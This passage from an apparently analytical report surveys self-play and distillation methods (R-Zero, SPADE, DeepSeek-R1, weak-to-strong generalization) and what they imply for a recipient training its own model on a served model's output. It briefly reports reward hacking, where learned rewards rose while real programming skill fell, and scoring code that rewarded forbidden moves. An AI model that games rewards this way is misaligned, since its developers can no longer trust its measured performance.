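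Neither formula distinguishes a hard problem from a badly posed one. Suppose a question has two equally defensible answers and the solver picks between them at random. In ten attempts, the more common answer appears about 62% of the time on average, so R-Zero's proposer receives a reward of about 0.75 for a question from which the solver learns nothing. Under Absolute Zero's formula, a program that prints a random digit would receive a reward of 0.875 whenever one guess in eight happened to be right, unless the program had been screened out first.

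### Gains and where they stop

Yu and colleagues, four of whom helped build R-Zero, report that both systems often level off quickly and may then get worse. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) measured when this happens. They compared R-Zero with G-Zero and their own system, J-Zero. G-Zero has no judge and builds its training pairs from hints that the proposer writes. J-Zero scores answers with a separate judge model, which it also trains. The results below are all for Qwen3-4B-Base.

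| System | What decides if an answer is good | Average before | Best average | Best round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero (Yu and colleagues' tests) | Python interpreter | 41.9 | 46.9 | – |
| R-Zero (Yu and colleagues' tests) | Majority vote | 41.9 | 48.2 | – |
| R-Zero (Chu and colleagues' tests) | Majority vote | 44.9 | 49.6 | 2 |
| G-Zero (Chu and colleagues' tests) | Effect of the proposer's hints | 44.9 | 47.4 | 2 |
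| J-Zero (Chu and colleagues' tests) | Judge that trains with the solver | 44.9 | 54.4 | 10, the last |

Absolute Zero, which had an exact checker, did slightly worse than the system that used majority votes. But it practised only on code, and these tests cover mathematics and general reasoning, so its score measures how well the practice carried over to other fields. Yu and colleagues also took that score from another paper instead of running Absolute Zero themselves.

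In Yu and colleagues' tests, R-Zero raised the GSM8K score from 72.6% to 90.6%, which accounts for about two points of its 6.3-point overall gain. Chu and colleagues measured the same base model at 87.0% without R-Zero training, so much of that rise depends on how the tester prompts and scores the base model.

J-Zero trains its judge on pairs of answers ranked by how the system produced them. The solver's answer ranks above the proposer's, because only the solver is trained to answer well. An answer assembled from solved sub-problems ranks above one written in a single go. Chu and colleagues checked these rankings with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. Its judgments matched the first rule 88% of the time at the start and about 66% later. They matched the second rule only 21% of the time in the first round, but 70% to 80% in later rounds, once the solver could handle the sub-problems.

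The continued improvement is encouraging for self-training, but the evidence has limits. The solver trained for only 150 steps over the ten rounds, while He and colleagues' most stable majority-vote run lasted about 1,000 steps before it collapsed. "Zero data" describes only the problems, because the judge started as an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on preference data that people had helped to curate. Most of the gain came without training the judge. With a frozen judge, the model still gained 7.8 of the 9.5 points on tasks with checkable answers and 6.8 of the 11.2 on open-ended tasks such as creative writing. Language models also score the open-ended tests, so part of that gain could reflect biases they share with the judge.

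### Questions from a search engine

A loop that draws only on its own weights can't learn new facts. *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) gives both the proposer and the solver a search engine over English Wikipedia. The proposer reads some passages and writes a question whose answer they contain, and the solver must search for that answer. Questions need between one and four search steps. If k of the solver's n attempts are right, the proposer's reward is (n − k)/(n − 1), or zero if all or none are right. With five attempts, the reward is 1 for a single success and 0.25 for four.

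Averaged over seven question-answering tests, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 30.4%, 31.9% and 32.6% after successive rounds, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 36.6%, 37.2% and 36.0%. Further rounds added little or nothing to either. The best scores are close to those of Search-R1, a search agent trained on human-written questions and answers, which reached 32.7% and 38.4%. Much of the ability came from the search engine, since the untrained models scored 27.0% and 30.4% when given retrieved passages. The larger model's decline may also be partly an engineering problem, because mismatched tokens between search steps made its training unstable more often.

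This check is weaker than checking with an interpreter. A program compares the solver's answer with the proposer's, but the proposer may have misread the passage or asked an ambiguous question. Yue, Upasani and colleagues say their design reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them.

### Environments written as code

A model can also write the whole reward environment, including the rules, the way to act and the code that scores the result. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), one model alternates between designing small games in Python and playing them. The designer also writes a hint for each game, which may give the key idea but not the answer. The agent plays the game with and without the hint, and the difference in its average score is called the regret:

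regret = average score with the hint − average score without it

In one audio puzzle the agent scored 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, so the regret, which is the difference between the two scores, was 0.35. Regret is near zero both for a game that the agent has mastered and for one that it can't win even with help. The designer can therefore use regret to distinguish a hard game from an impossible one, which it can't do from the success rate alone. But regret made up only 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% was for games that the agent won 40% to 60% of the time, so the designer could still receive that part of the reward for a game decided by a coin toss.

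The test averages cover eight collections of problems that weren't used in training.

| Model | Before | 400 hand-engineered environments | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 38.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 49.8 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 50.2 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

These models had already been post-trained, as deployed models are, and the largest gained the most. Its scores rose by an average of 13.2 points on four collections of puzzles that resemble the training games, but by only 2.9 points on competition mathematics, science and programming. When the model designed simulated tools and databases instead of games, its score rose from 62.0% to 75.9% on one test of multi-step tool use and from 49.0% to 52.6% on another.

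Liu, Yu and colleagues also removed parts of the system from the 30B run. Each batch of games normally drew on documents from 10,000 mathematics and 5,000 science texts, all human-written. Without these documents, the best average was 53.5, and late in training the designer wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row. Without the memory of past games, the best average was 53.2. A run that kept the documents but neither trained the designer nor gave it a memory ended at 40.5, well below the untrained model.

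Another variant trained the agent on a fixed set of games written by GPT-5.5, a much stronger model. It scored 53.0, a gain about a third as large as SPADE's. This is the closest case to a recipient with hosted access that asks the served model for practice environments and trains its own model on them. Such a recipient could do better than this variant by requesting new environments as its model improved. It could also run the full loop on its own model without the host. The experiment changed the designer, the memory and the timing together, so it doesn't show which of them mattered most.

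### Simulators that the model can write but not follow

*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) gives the clearest example of a model teaching itself something it couldn't do. A causal simulator is a program in which each variable depends on others by explicit rules. Running it can answer questions about what would happen if someone changed a variable, or what would have happened if an earlier value had been different. Language models often get these questions wrong even when given all the rules.

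Qwen2.5-7B wrote simulators one variable at a time, with nonsense names so that it couldn't rely on remembered facts. An interpreter ran the simulators to get the right answers to questions about them. The model then attempted the questions and trained on its correct solutions, as in STaR, starting with simulators of two variables and moving up to eight. Its accuracy rose clearly, by about as much as when GPT-5 wrote the simulators.

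Writing one rule is much easier than tracing all of them, and the interpreter traces them without error. The writer therefore only needs to produce valid rules, which may be why a stronger writer made so little difference.

Astorga and colleagues call this "one-step bootstrapping". The model wrote one set of simulators and trained on them. The improved model didn't write harder simulators for another cycle, so the experiment can't show whether the gains would continue.

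In another experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on GPT-5's simulators improved from 14.7% to 39.2% on problems with nonsense variables, close to GPT-5.5's 44.7%. On simulators about medicine, it improved from 18.3% to 31.1%, far below GPT-5.5's 60.9%. Much of the skill didn't carry over to a new subject, even though the kind of reasoning was the same.

### What people still supplied

"Zero data" usually means that nobody supplied questions with answers. People still supplied most of what made the answers reliable or the problems varied.

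| System | Written by the model | Supplied by people |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Programs and inputs | Python interpreter and three forms of question |
| R-Zero | Questions; majority answers serve as labels | Reward formula and repetition penalty |
| J-Zero | Tasks and pairs of answers | Pretrained judge and rules for ranking the pairs |
| Dr. Zero | Questions and answers | Search engine and Wikipedia |
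| SPADE | Games or tools, scoring code and hints | Interpreter, source documents, list of skills and validity checks |
| CauSim | Rules of each simulator | Interpreter, building procedure, question types and order of difficulty |

A recipient could get nearly all of this cheaply, since interpreters and Wikipedia are free and many reward models are public. Small amounts of human material can also help. Yu and colleagues showed the proposer a few examples from a pool of human-labelled questions and included the pool in the solver's training. With about 2,300 such questions, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 55.1, compared with 53.7 for R-Zero. With about 11,600, it averaged 56.7, slightly above a model trained on the full set of 232,000.

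### Why the loops stall

Self-play systems drift towards problems that are either trivial or unsolvable, according to *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi et al., 2026). One of Absolute Zero's trivial problems was a program that returns its input. The reward formula gives zero for such a problem, but that alone doesn't steer the proposer away from it, because if every problem in a batch earns zero, the rewards contain no information about how to improve.

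They argue that the loop keeps producing data without giving the model more to learn. They measure learnable information with epiplexity, which is low both for trivial problems and for problems so hard that they look like noise. A useful problem is easy to write and check but moderately hard to solve. For example, a computer can multiply 61 by 83 instantly, but finding the factors of 5,063 takes some work. If the factors were hundreds of digits long, the problem would still be easy to write but too hard to be useful for training.

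In small experiments with the types of task used in Absolute Zero, Liu, Qi and colleagues found that problems from stronger proposers contained more learnable information. Tasks that involved finding a program from examples contained more of it than tasks that involved predicting a program's output or input. During self-play, the measured information fluctuated instead of growing, while the solver got worse and the proposer's problems became repetitive. This fits their account but doesn't establish that a lack of learnable information caused the decline.

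They recommend three changes: updating the proposer and checker as the solver improves, increasing the model's size or thinking time, and having the system seek outside material that suits its current level. SPADE's results support the first and third. The second would be hard for a recipient whose served model is fixed and whose compute is capped, though more thinking time requires no extra weights.

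### Screening the problems

A different explanation is the quality of the problems that reach the solver. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes self-play as depending on both screening the data and anchoring the reward to reality, and as collapsing by default when either fails. In the original experiments, reported in *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026), one of these conditions mattered more than the other.

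Pu and colleagues had a model write Python programs and predict their output. A filter admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. They varied this filter separately from the reward for predictions, which was based on either the true output or agreement among the model's own answers. They repeated the tests in a tiny language in which every program gives one definite number.

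| Screen | Solver's reward | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | True output | Under 1% | 50–58% |
| Off | Agreement | Under 1% | 18–38% |

With the screen on, the model learned under every reward tested. Without it, the model collapsed in Python even when the reward used true outputs, because the training set filled with programs whose output depended on chance or on details of the machine. Such programs can't be written in the tiny language, and there the true-output reward kept the model near its starting accuracy. The agreement reward still failed there, because the solver's answers can match each other and still be wrong.

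When the solver was rewarded for agreement and the screen was off, the collapse happened faster if the proposer had access to true outputs. Pu and colleagues think this access led the proposer to write cleaner problems, on which the solver reached a false consensus sooner.

The proposer's reward in these experiments may have made the unscreened runs worse. The reward was 1 − p, where p is the solver's success rate on a problem, even when p was 0, so problems the solver never solved earned the most. Absolute Zero's formula gives those problems no reward.

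Pu and colleagues' success with agreement rewards and a screen also conflicts with He and colleagues' majority-vote runs, which collapsed on ordinary mathematics problems with definite answers. Two differences may explain the conflict. Pu and colleagues' model kept getting new problems, while He and colleagues' model repeated the same ones, and predicting a program's output may produce fewer confident mistakes than competition mathematics. Neither paper tests these explanations, so it would be unsafe to conclude that screening is enough in every field.

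With only partial screening, test accuracy was a late sign of the problem. When 5% of the failing programs got through, the gap between the solver's agreement and its true accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy did not fall until much more bad data got through.

### Which problems a model can usefully write

A model can learn to do new things from problems it writes itself, provided something else works out the answers. An interpreter can run rules that the model can't reliably trace, and a search engine can return facts that the model never learned. The limit is the range of problems the model can write. SPADE's designer can't write an environment more complex than the model can express, and without outside documents it soon repeats itself. The main scores in these experiments measure single attempts, so they don't show how many of the newly solved problems the base model would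 have solved with a few hundred tries.

Having a model write its own problems suits code, formal proofs, games and simulated tools because a computer can check each result. But if the model also writes the scoring code, the interpreter guarantees only that the code runs as written, not that the scoring is correct. For example, a game's scoring code may reward a move that the game's instructions forbid.

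No program can supply the missing check for claims about the physical world. A simulator can compute a drug's effect on a tumour under given rules, but only an experiment can show that the rules are true. Even copying known rules correctly is difficult. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded in 52 of 100 trials when turning a standard scale for stroke severity into a program, and Astorga and colleagues could identify the successes only because they had a reference version that people had checked by hand.

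Advice, persuasion and long-term plans have no automatic check. People can judge how good an answer sounds, and a model can be trained to imitate their judgments, but it may take years to find out whether a plan works. Among the dangers a cautious government worries about, cyber attacks are therefore the one this kind of training is most likely to worsen, since a model can also write the practice systems to attack.

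## Experiments in which a student outperforms the model that wrote its data

A recipient with hosted access can't change the served model, but it can save the model's output and train another model, the student, on it. Researchers have trained students that score higher than the models or people they learned from, although plain imitation would make a student about as good as its source at best. Some researchers discarded the source's failures, some combined data from many authors so that their errors cancelled out, and some chose students that already had knowledge missing from the source's answers.

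### Keeping only the correct answers

A student can outperform the model that wrote its data if the data is filtered to keep only solutions with correct final answers, because the student then doesn't learn to imitate the model's wrong answers. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the strongest available model is the best source of this data when the computing budget is fixed.

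A model with P parameters needs about 2P floating-point operations to generate a token. If solutions are about equally long, the compute that generates one solution from a large model can generate P_large / P_small solutions from a small one. For Google's Gemma2 models with 27 and 9 billion parameters, the ratio is three. Bansal and colleagues compared one solution per problem from the 27B model with three from the 9B model, and then ten with thirty. They used a program to keep only the solutions whose final answers matched the answer key, and trained three student models on each set.

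The table compares the cheap model's data with the costly model's. Coverage is the share of problems with at least one correct solution, and diversity is the average number of different correct solutions per problem. The student rows give relative differences in accuracy, so +6% would mean 42.4% rather than 40%.

| Cheap data compared with costly data | MATH, 3 vs 1 | MATH, 30 vs 10 | GSM8K, 3 vs 1 | GSM8K, 30 vs 10 |
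|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | +11% | +6% | +8% | +1% |
| Diversity | +86% | +125% | +134% | +158% |
| Accuracy of Gemma-7B | +6% | +5.8% | +4.2% | +1.3% |
| Accuracy of Gemma2-9B | +3.8% | +2% | +1.5% | Equal |
| Accuracy of Gemma2-27B | +5.8% | +4.3% | +1.2% | +1.5% |

The last row is the most surprising, because the 27B model learned more from the weaker model's solutions than from its own.

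The weaker model's data also had a higher rate of false positives, which are solutions with a right answer but wrong reasoning. The difference was 7 percentage points on MATH and 2 on GSM8K. These figures come from reading 50 solutions per model, so the MATH difference amounts to three or four solutions, though an automatic judge found a similar trend in a larger sample. The problem didn't seem to carry over to the students, whose false-positive rates were about the same whichever data they had trained on.

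When the stronger model uses three times as much compute per attempt, the weaker model solves more hard problems with the same compute only if its success rate on them is more than about a third of the stronger model's. For example, if the weaker model solves a problem in 15% of attempts and the stronger one in 30%, three attempts by the weaker model succeed at least once 39% of the time, compared with 30% for one attempt by the stronger model. If the rates are 1% and 5%, thirty attempts by the weaker model succeed at least once 26% of the time, compared with 40% for ten by the stronger model.

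The cheaper model's advantage grows with the price difference. In August 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro cost 35 times as much per token as Gemini 1.5 Flash. For the same money, Flash's solutions covered 81% of the MATH problems and Pro's covered 61%, and students trained on Flash's data did better by 11% to 32%. Training on five Flash solutions per problem, at about a seventh of the cost, also gave better results than training on one from Pro.

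The weaker model's advantage depends on how solutions are checked and how the budget is counted. Without an answer key, the stronger Gemma model's data was slightly better, whether unfiltered or filtered by a language model, although Flash's data still beat Pro's. Results in programming were mixed. When each Gemma model supplied one solution per problem, the stronger model's data produced better students. A recipient with an answer key therefore has little reason to prefer a newer model as a source of data if the host charges by computation, but a stronger model becomes more valuable if the host caps the number of requests.

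*OpenThoughts* (2025) compared several models as sources of reasoning examples and found that the best teacher need not have the best test scores. Students trained on QwQ-32B's examples outperformed those trained on DeepSeek-R1's by 1.9% in programming and 2.6% in mathematics, although DeepSeek-R1 itself scored much higher on several tests.

### Averaging out mistakes

Errors can also cancel out without a checker. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on records of chess games between human players below a certain rating. The records contained only the moves and results, and the models learned to predict what came next.

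The chess models' playing strength depended on temperature, which controls how randomly they choose moves. At a temperature of 1, a model picks moves according to the probabilities it assigns them. Near zero, it almost always picks the most probable move. At very low temperature, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at roughly 1450 to 1500. At a temperature of 1, neither model played above the maximum rating in its training data.

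Zhang and colleagues prove, in an idealised setting, why temperature matters. A perfect imitator plays each move as often as its sources do on average, so it can't outperform the best of them. Always picking the most probable move, as a model does at temperature zero, is instead like taking a vote. Suppose ten players each know the best move in a different tenth of all positions, and elsewhere choose at random among 20 legal moves. Each plays the best move 14.5% of the time. In every position, their combined games give the best move a probability of 14.5% and each other move 4.5%. A model that always picks the most probable move therefore plays the best one every time.

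The vote fails when the players make the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this limited their third model, which trained on players rated up to 1500 and didn't surpass them. Its training games had less varied moves than the other two sets. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied simulated experts with different areas of knowledge and also found that diverse data helps a model surpass its sources.

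A recipient with access to only one served model gains less from training a student on its output than the chess results suggest. The theory covers a single source that makes random errors, but in that case the student learns to give the source's most common answer. The recipient could get the same answer by asking the served model several times and taking a vote, so the student mainly avoids repeated requests. To gain more, the recipient would have to combine the served model's text with text from models that make different mistakes. Even then, Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

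### Students that know more than their teachers

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, using a weak model to stand in for the people. They fine-tuned a small model on true answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger pretrained model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained the large model on true answers to get a ceiling for comparison.

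Their measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The share of the gap recovered is the student's gain over its teacher divided by the gain it would have made if trained on true answers. It is 0 if the student only matches its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have with true answers. In a *Trust Functions* (2026) experiment on questions about social situations, a 1-billion-parameter teacher scored 38.5%. A 13-billion-parameter student scored 67.0% when trained on the teacher's labels and 70.3% when trained on true answers. Its gain over the teacher was 28.5 percentage points with the teacher's labels and 31.8 with true answers, so the share recovered was 90%.

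However, this student scored 62.2% before it had seen any of the teacher's labels, which the same formula counts as recovering 75% of the gap. *Trust Functions* instead measures recovery as the share of the possible improvement that the labels added, which here is 4.8 of 8.1 points, or 59%. A high share in Burns and colleagues' sense can therefore reflect what the student could already do more than what the labels taught it.

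In the 2023 experiments, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap on language tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. With the weakest teacher, which was similar to GPT-2, GPT-4 recovered about 25%. This rose to nearly 80% when training also rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own answers, even when they differed from the teacher's. On chess puzzles, students recovered close to none of the gap with the weakest teachers, but could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. In predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, students usually recovered about 10%.

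The student surpasses its teacher because the task is easier to learn than the teacher's mistakes. Larger students copied fewer of those mistakes, but with enough training they learn them too, and their accuracy falls. Stopping training at the best point would have added about 15 points to the share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks, but finding that point requires the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory, that the main limits are the teacher's errors and excessive training on its labels.

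The methods have since improved greatly, at least on small models. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent a week tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a task of judging chat responses. Nine Claude agents then spent five days searching for better methods, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. Their best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming.

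These numbers are higher than a recipient without true answers could achieve. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against the true labels, so the search for a method used outside information even though the training didn't. The second-best method made results worse in programming because it relied on the student's own untrained judgments, which were poor there. When the team tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, the gain was within the noise.

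### Reasoning copied from a weaker model

Labels give a student only the answers. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had weak models write full rationales, which are closer to what a recipient would collect from a served model. The teachers were small Qwen2.5 models trained with reinforcement learning. The student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had not been trained this way and scored 60.2% on MATH problems. Reinforcement learning with an answer key would have raised its score to 80.2%.

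| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student trained on all rationales | Student trained on those with right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 32.2% | 52.0% | 69.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 59.0% | 71.2% | 79.0% |

Training on unfiltered text from the weakest teacher made the student worse, but filtering that teacher's text with the answer key produced a gain of 9 points. With the better teacher, the student outscored its teacher by 20 points, recovering 94% of the gap (20.0 of 21.2 points).

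A teacher that solves a third of the problems is unlikely to have taught the student new mathematics. More plausibly, the rationales showed the student how to lay out a long solution using mathematics it had learned in pretraining. Yuan and colleagues also found that a teacher's clear, well-structured reasoning mattered more than its size or accuracy. They scored one attempt per problem, so the results don't show whether the student learned to solve problems that it couldn't already have solved given many attempts.

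### Learning from the difference between two weak models

Text from weaker models can help a stronger student, even without an answer key, if the training uses comparisons. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate responses from weaker models, and its average score fell from 63.9 to 56.1. They then paired the same responses with even weaker ones. Training the model to favour the better response in each pair raised its score to 64.5.

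The idea is that a student can learn from the difference between a poor response and a worse one, and improve beyond both examples. In a test with an artificial goal, writing more bold headings, the preferred responses had three headings and the rejected ones two. After training on these pairs, the model went from an average of 5.9 headings to 81. Because the model learned to add headings without learning when to stop, anyone training on such data would still need a way to tell when further training does harm.

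On a larger scale, Geng and colleagues trained an 8B model on pairs of responses, one from a 3B model and one from a 1.5B model. Across 11 tests, the 8B model matched Tülu 3, an openly documented model whose developers had used far stronger models to write and grade the same kind of data. A recipient could build such pairs using only text from a served model and any smaller public model. But the 8B student was already about as capable as the better of its two teachers, or more so, before this training.

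### What pretraining contributes

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how much the student's pretraining matters. They took 471 checkpoints from the pretraining of two models with about 7 billion parameters each, and trained each checkpoint on labels from a 1-billion-parameter teacher. The task was to judge which responses were more helpful or less harmful. The earliest checkpoints did worse than the teacher. Later ones did better, though the gains eventually levelled off. Training changed only a small output layer, so whatever let the later checkpoints surpass the teacher was already in their pretrained weights.

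A weak model can also help during pretraining, but the gains are small. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens of real text while also training it to match a teacher's probabilities for each next token. A teacher with less than half as many parameters and three fifths as much training raised the student's average accuracy on 15 tests by a relative 1.3%. Two ordinary runs that differed only in random seed were about 0.5% apart, so part of that gain may be chance. A same-sized teacher trained on six times the student's data gave a 4.3% gain, while two larger teachers trained on that much data gave 3.5% and 2.8%. The method needs the teacher's full probabilities as well as real text, so it is better suited to a recipient that holds the served model's weights than to one with hosted access.

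Synthetic text can also be used in pretraining. In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) describe a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model that surpassed GPT-4, the main teacher of the Phi series, on science and mathematics questions. They credit their data generation and post-training methods, but the model also learned from ordinary web text and code.

### Which base model the recipient has

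A recipient with no strong pretrained model of its own can't count on repeating these results. If its model resembles Yao and colleagues' early versions, training on the served model's text will at best bring it closer to the served model's capability. To surpass it, the recipient would first have to pay for a large pretraining run, which a treaty like MIRI's would restrict.

Open-weight models remove this obstacle for anyone with training hardware. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), for example, uses five public Qwen and Llama models as students, in versions without chat training because these have more room to improve. A recipient could likewise fine-tune the best public base model on data written by the served model. If the base model's pretraining is better than the served model's, the student may well outperform the served model.

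The served model may not be essential to that outcome, though. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the same student improved slightly more through reinforcement learning with an answer key than through training on the weak teacher's rationales. The teacher mainly made the improvement cheaper. If a host blocked the use of its text for training, the gains would be more expensive, but in mathematics and programming a recipient with a strong base model, training hardware and a good checker could still make them.

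The served model's text could matter more where no checker exists, because labels and comparisons can still bring out what the student learned in pretraining. In biology, that would include whatever the public base model learned from the scientific literature. A government that withholds its newest model to keep such knowledge from a recipient would have to consider both what public base models already contain and what the served model can do.

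## Large systems trained this way, and what they needed

Most of the experiments so far used small models and short training runs. Companies have run the same kinds of loops on thousands of chips and seen much larger gains. Those gains are harder to explain because a company building its best system changes many things at once and has little reason to test which changes mattered.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero is the clearest case of a system going far past its starting point on its own data. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started with random weights and gave the program only the rules of each game. For every position, its neural network outputs a probability for each move, p, and a prediction of the final result, v. A tree search uses both to explore possible continuations and produces better move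 probabilities, π. The program plays itself to the end of the game, and the rules supply the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then minimises

(z − v)² − Σ π · log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the prediction towards the real result, and the second pulls the network's moves towards those the search preferred.

In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It had overtaken Stockfish after only four hours of training, but it used 5,000 specialised Google chips to generate games and 64 chips of a newer type to train the network.

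Board games suit self-play in ways that few other tasks do. Every position arises from one starting position, so nobody has to collect problems. The opponent is always about as strong as the player, so the games never become too easy or too hard, and the rules determine the result of each game without error. Even with these advantages, the skill didn't transfer between games. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess can't play Go well.

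DeepSeek tried to apply AlphaZero's method to language models but abandoned the attempt. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, there are so many possible texts that the team had to cap how many continuations the search could explore, and the search then got stuck on mediocre solutions. The team also struggled to train a network to judge unfinished solutions, as AlphaZero's network judges unfinished games. It scored complete attempts instead.

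### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek released R1-Zero in January 2025 and described it in *Nature* that September. The team used GRPO to train DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only been pretrained, on problems with checkable answers but no worked solutions. Training ran for 10,400 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million attempts in all.

The table compares R1-Zero with its base model and with DeepSeek-V3, which the company made from the same base model by ordinary post-training. A dash means *DeepSeek-R1* gives no score for the base model.

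| Test | Base model | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 15.6% | 39.2% | 77.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | – | 59.1% | 75.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | – | 36.2% | 50.0% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 20.1% | 24.9% | 30.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 87.1% | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | – | 42.0% | 43.2% |
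| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 58.6% | 86.1% | 46.6% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | – | 49.6% | 12.2% |

The large gains are on the kinds of task the training rewarded. R1-Zero did little better than V3 at repairing software, and DeepSeek says it had done little reinforcement learning there because the tests take so long to run. R1-Zero was worse than V3 at following detailed instructions, which the training didn't reward. Its higher score on SimpleQA is less expected, since marking mathematics answers right or wrong can't teach a model facts such as who won a prize. Perhaps reasoning at length helped the model recall facts it had already learned.

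The science score matters to a government worried about biology. DeepSeek's training problems included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, about 31% of them in biology and 47% in chemistry. Reinforcement learning can work in subjects that no computer program can check, provided people have written exam questions with answers. But GPQA is also multiple-choice, so the gain shows better exam performance and is little evidence of ability in laboratory work.

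The run used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for 198 hours. DeepSeek puts the cost at $202,000, assuming $2 per chip-hour and excluding the base model and all earlier experiments. Some of the improvement came from letting the model write more. At step 8,200, the team doubled the maximum answer length to about 65,000 tokens, and accuracy and answer length both jumped. Each answer from the improved model therefore takes more compute to generate.

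These scores measure single attempts, so they don't settle the dispute over what a base model could solve with hundreds of tries.

DeepSeek then put R1-Zero's successors through another cycle to make R1. It trained the base model again on about 600,000 filtered reasoning solutions written by an intermediate model and 200,000 other examples, then applied more reinforcement learning. R1 followed instructions far better than R1-Zero, and its programming contest rating was 2029, compared with 1444 for R1-Zero. In mathematics, where R1-Zero had already improved most, R1 gained only two points on AIME, reaching 79.8%. Its GPQA score fell by four points.

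In the last stage, DeepSeek also used learned reward models, which are weaker checkers, for general questions. It used them only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps because longer use led to reward hacking. In one run, the reward kept rising while performance in programming contests fell.

### What the base model contributed

R1-Zero's $202,000 training run started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which was very expensive to train. The base model has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

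DeepSeek had first tried the method on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and their answers became repetitive as they grew longer. The method later worked on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model with specialised mathematical training, so size wasn't the only obstacle. That model reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, while the version that Qwen's developers had post-trained scored 7.9%.

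R1-Zero may have learned some of its reasoning from stronger models, because the web pages in V3-Base's pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it didn't add such text deliberately. The Qwen experiment partly addresses this problem. Qwen2-Math-7B came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, so it can't have been trained on o1's output. Its gain suggests that reinforcement learning can produce long reasoning without examples from o1, but doesn't rule out help from earlier models such as GPT-4, whose answers were already common on the web.

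Leaked test questions are a smaller worry. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematical texts that overlapped with its tests, but its filter couldn't catch paraphrases. R1 still solved 75% of the problems in AIME 2025, a competition held after its training, so memorization explains at most a small part of its math score.

For a recipient whose own model is weaker than the served model, the most useful comparison in *DeepSeek-R1* is between two ways of training Qwen2.5-32B:

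| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Fine-tuning on R1's 800,000 examples | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| R1 itself, for comparison | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

Imitating a stronger model improved the student much more than its own trial and error did, but the student still scored below its teacher on all three tests. A recipient with hosted access could imitate the served model to catch up with it, but would need something more to surpass it. The obvious candidate is reinforcement learning after the imitation, a step DeepSeek left out but expected to raise the scores substantially.

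A recipient may not have to pay for a strong base model. DeepSeek published R1's weights four months after o1 first appeared, and R1 matched o1's December 2024 version on AIME, scoring 79.8% to o1's 79.2%. On SimpleQA, R1 scored 30.1% and o1 scored 47.0%. The gap between public and closed models can therefore be a few months in mathematics but wide in factual knowledge, though one comparison from early 2025 doesn't show how wide it is now.

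### DeepSeekMath-V2: training the grader too

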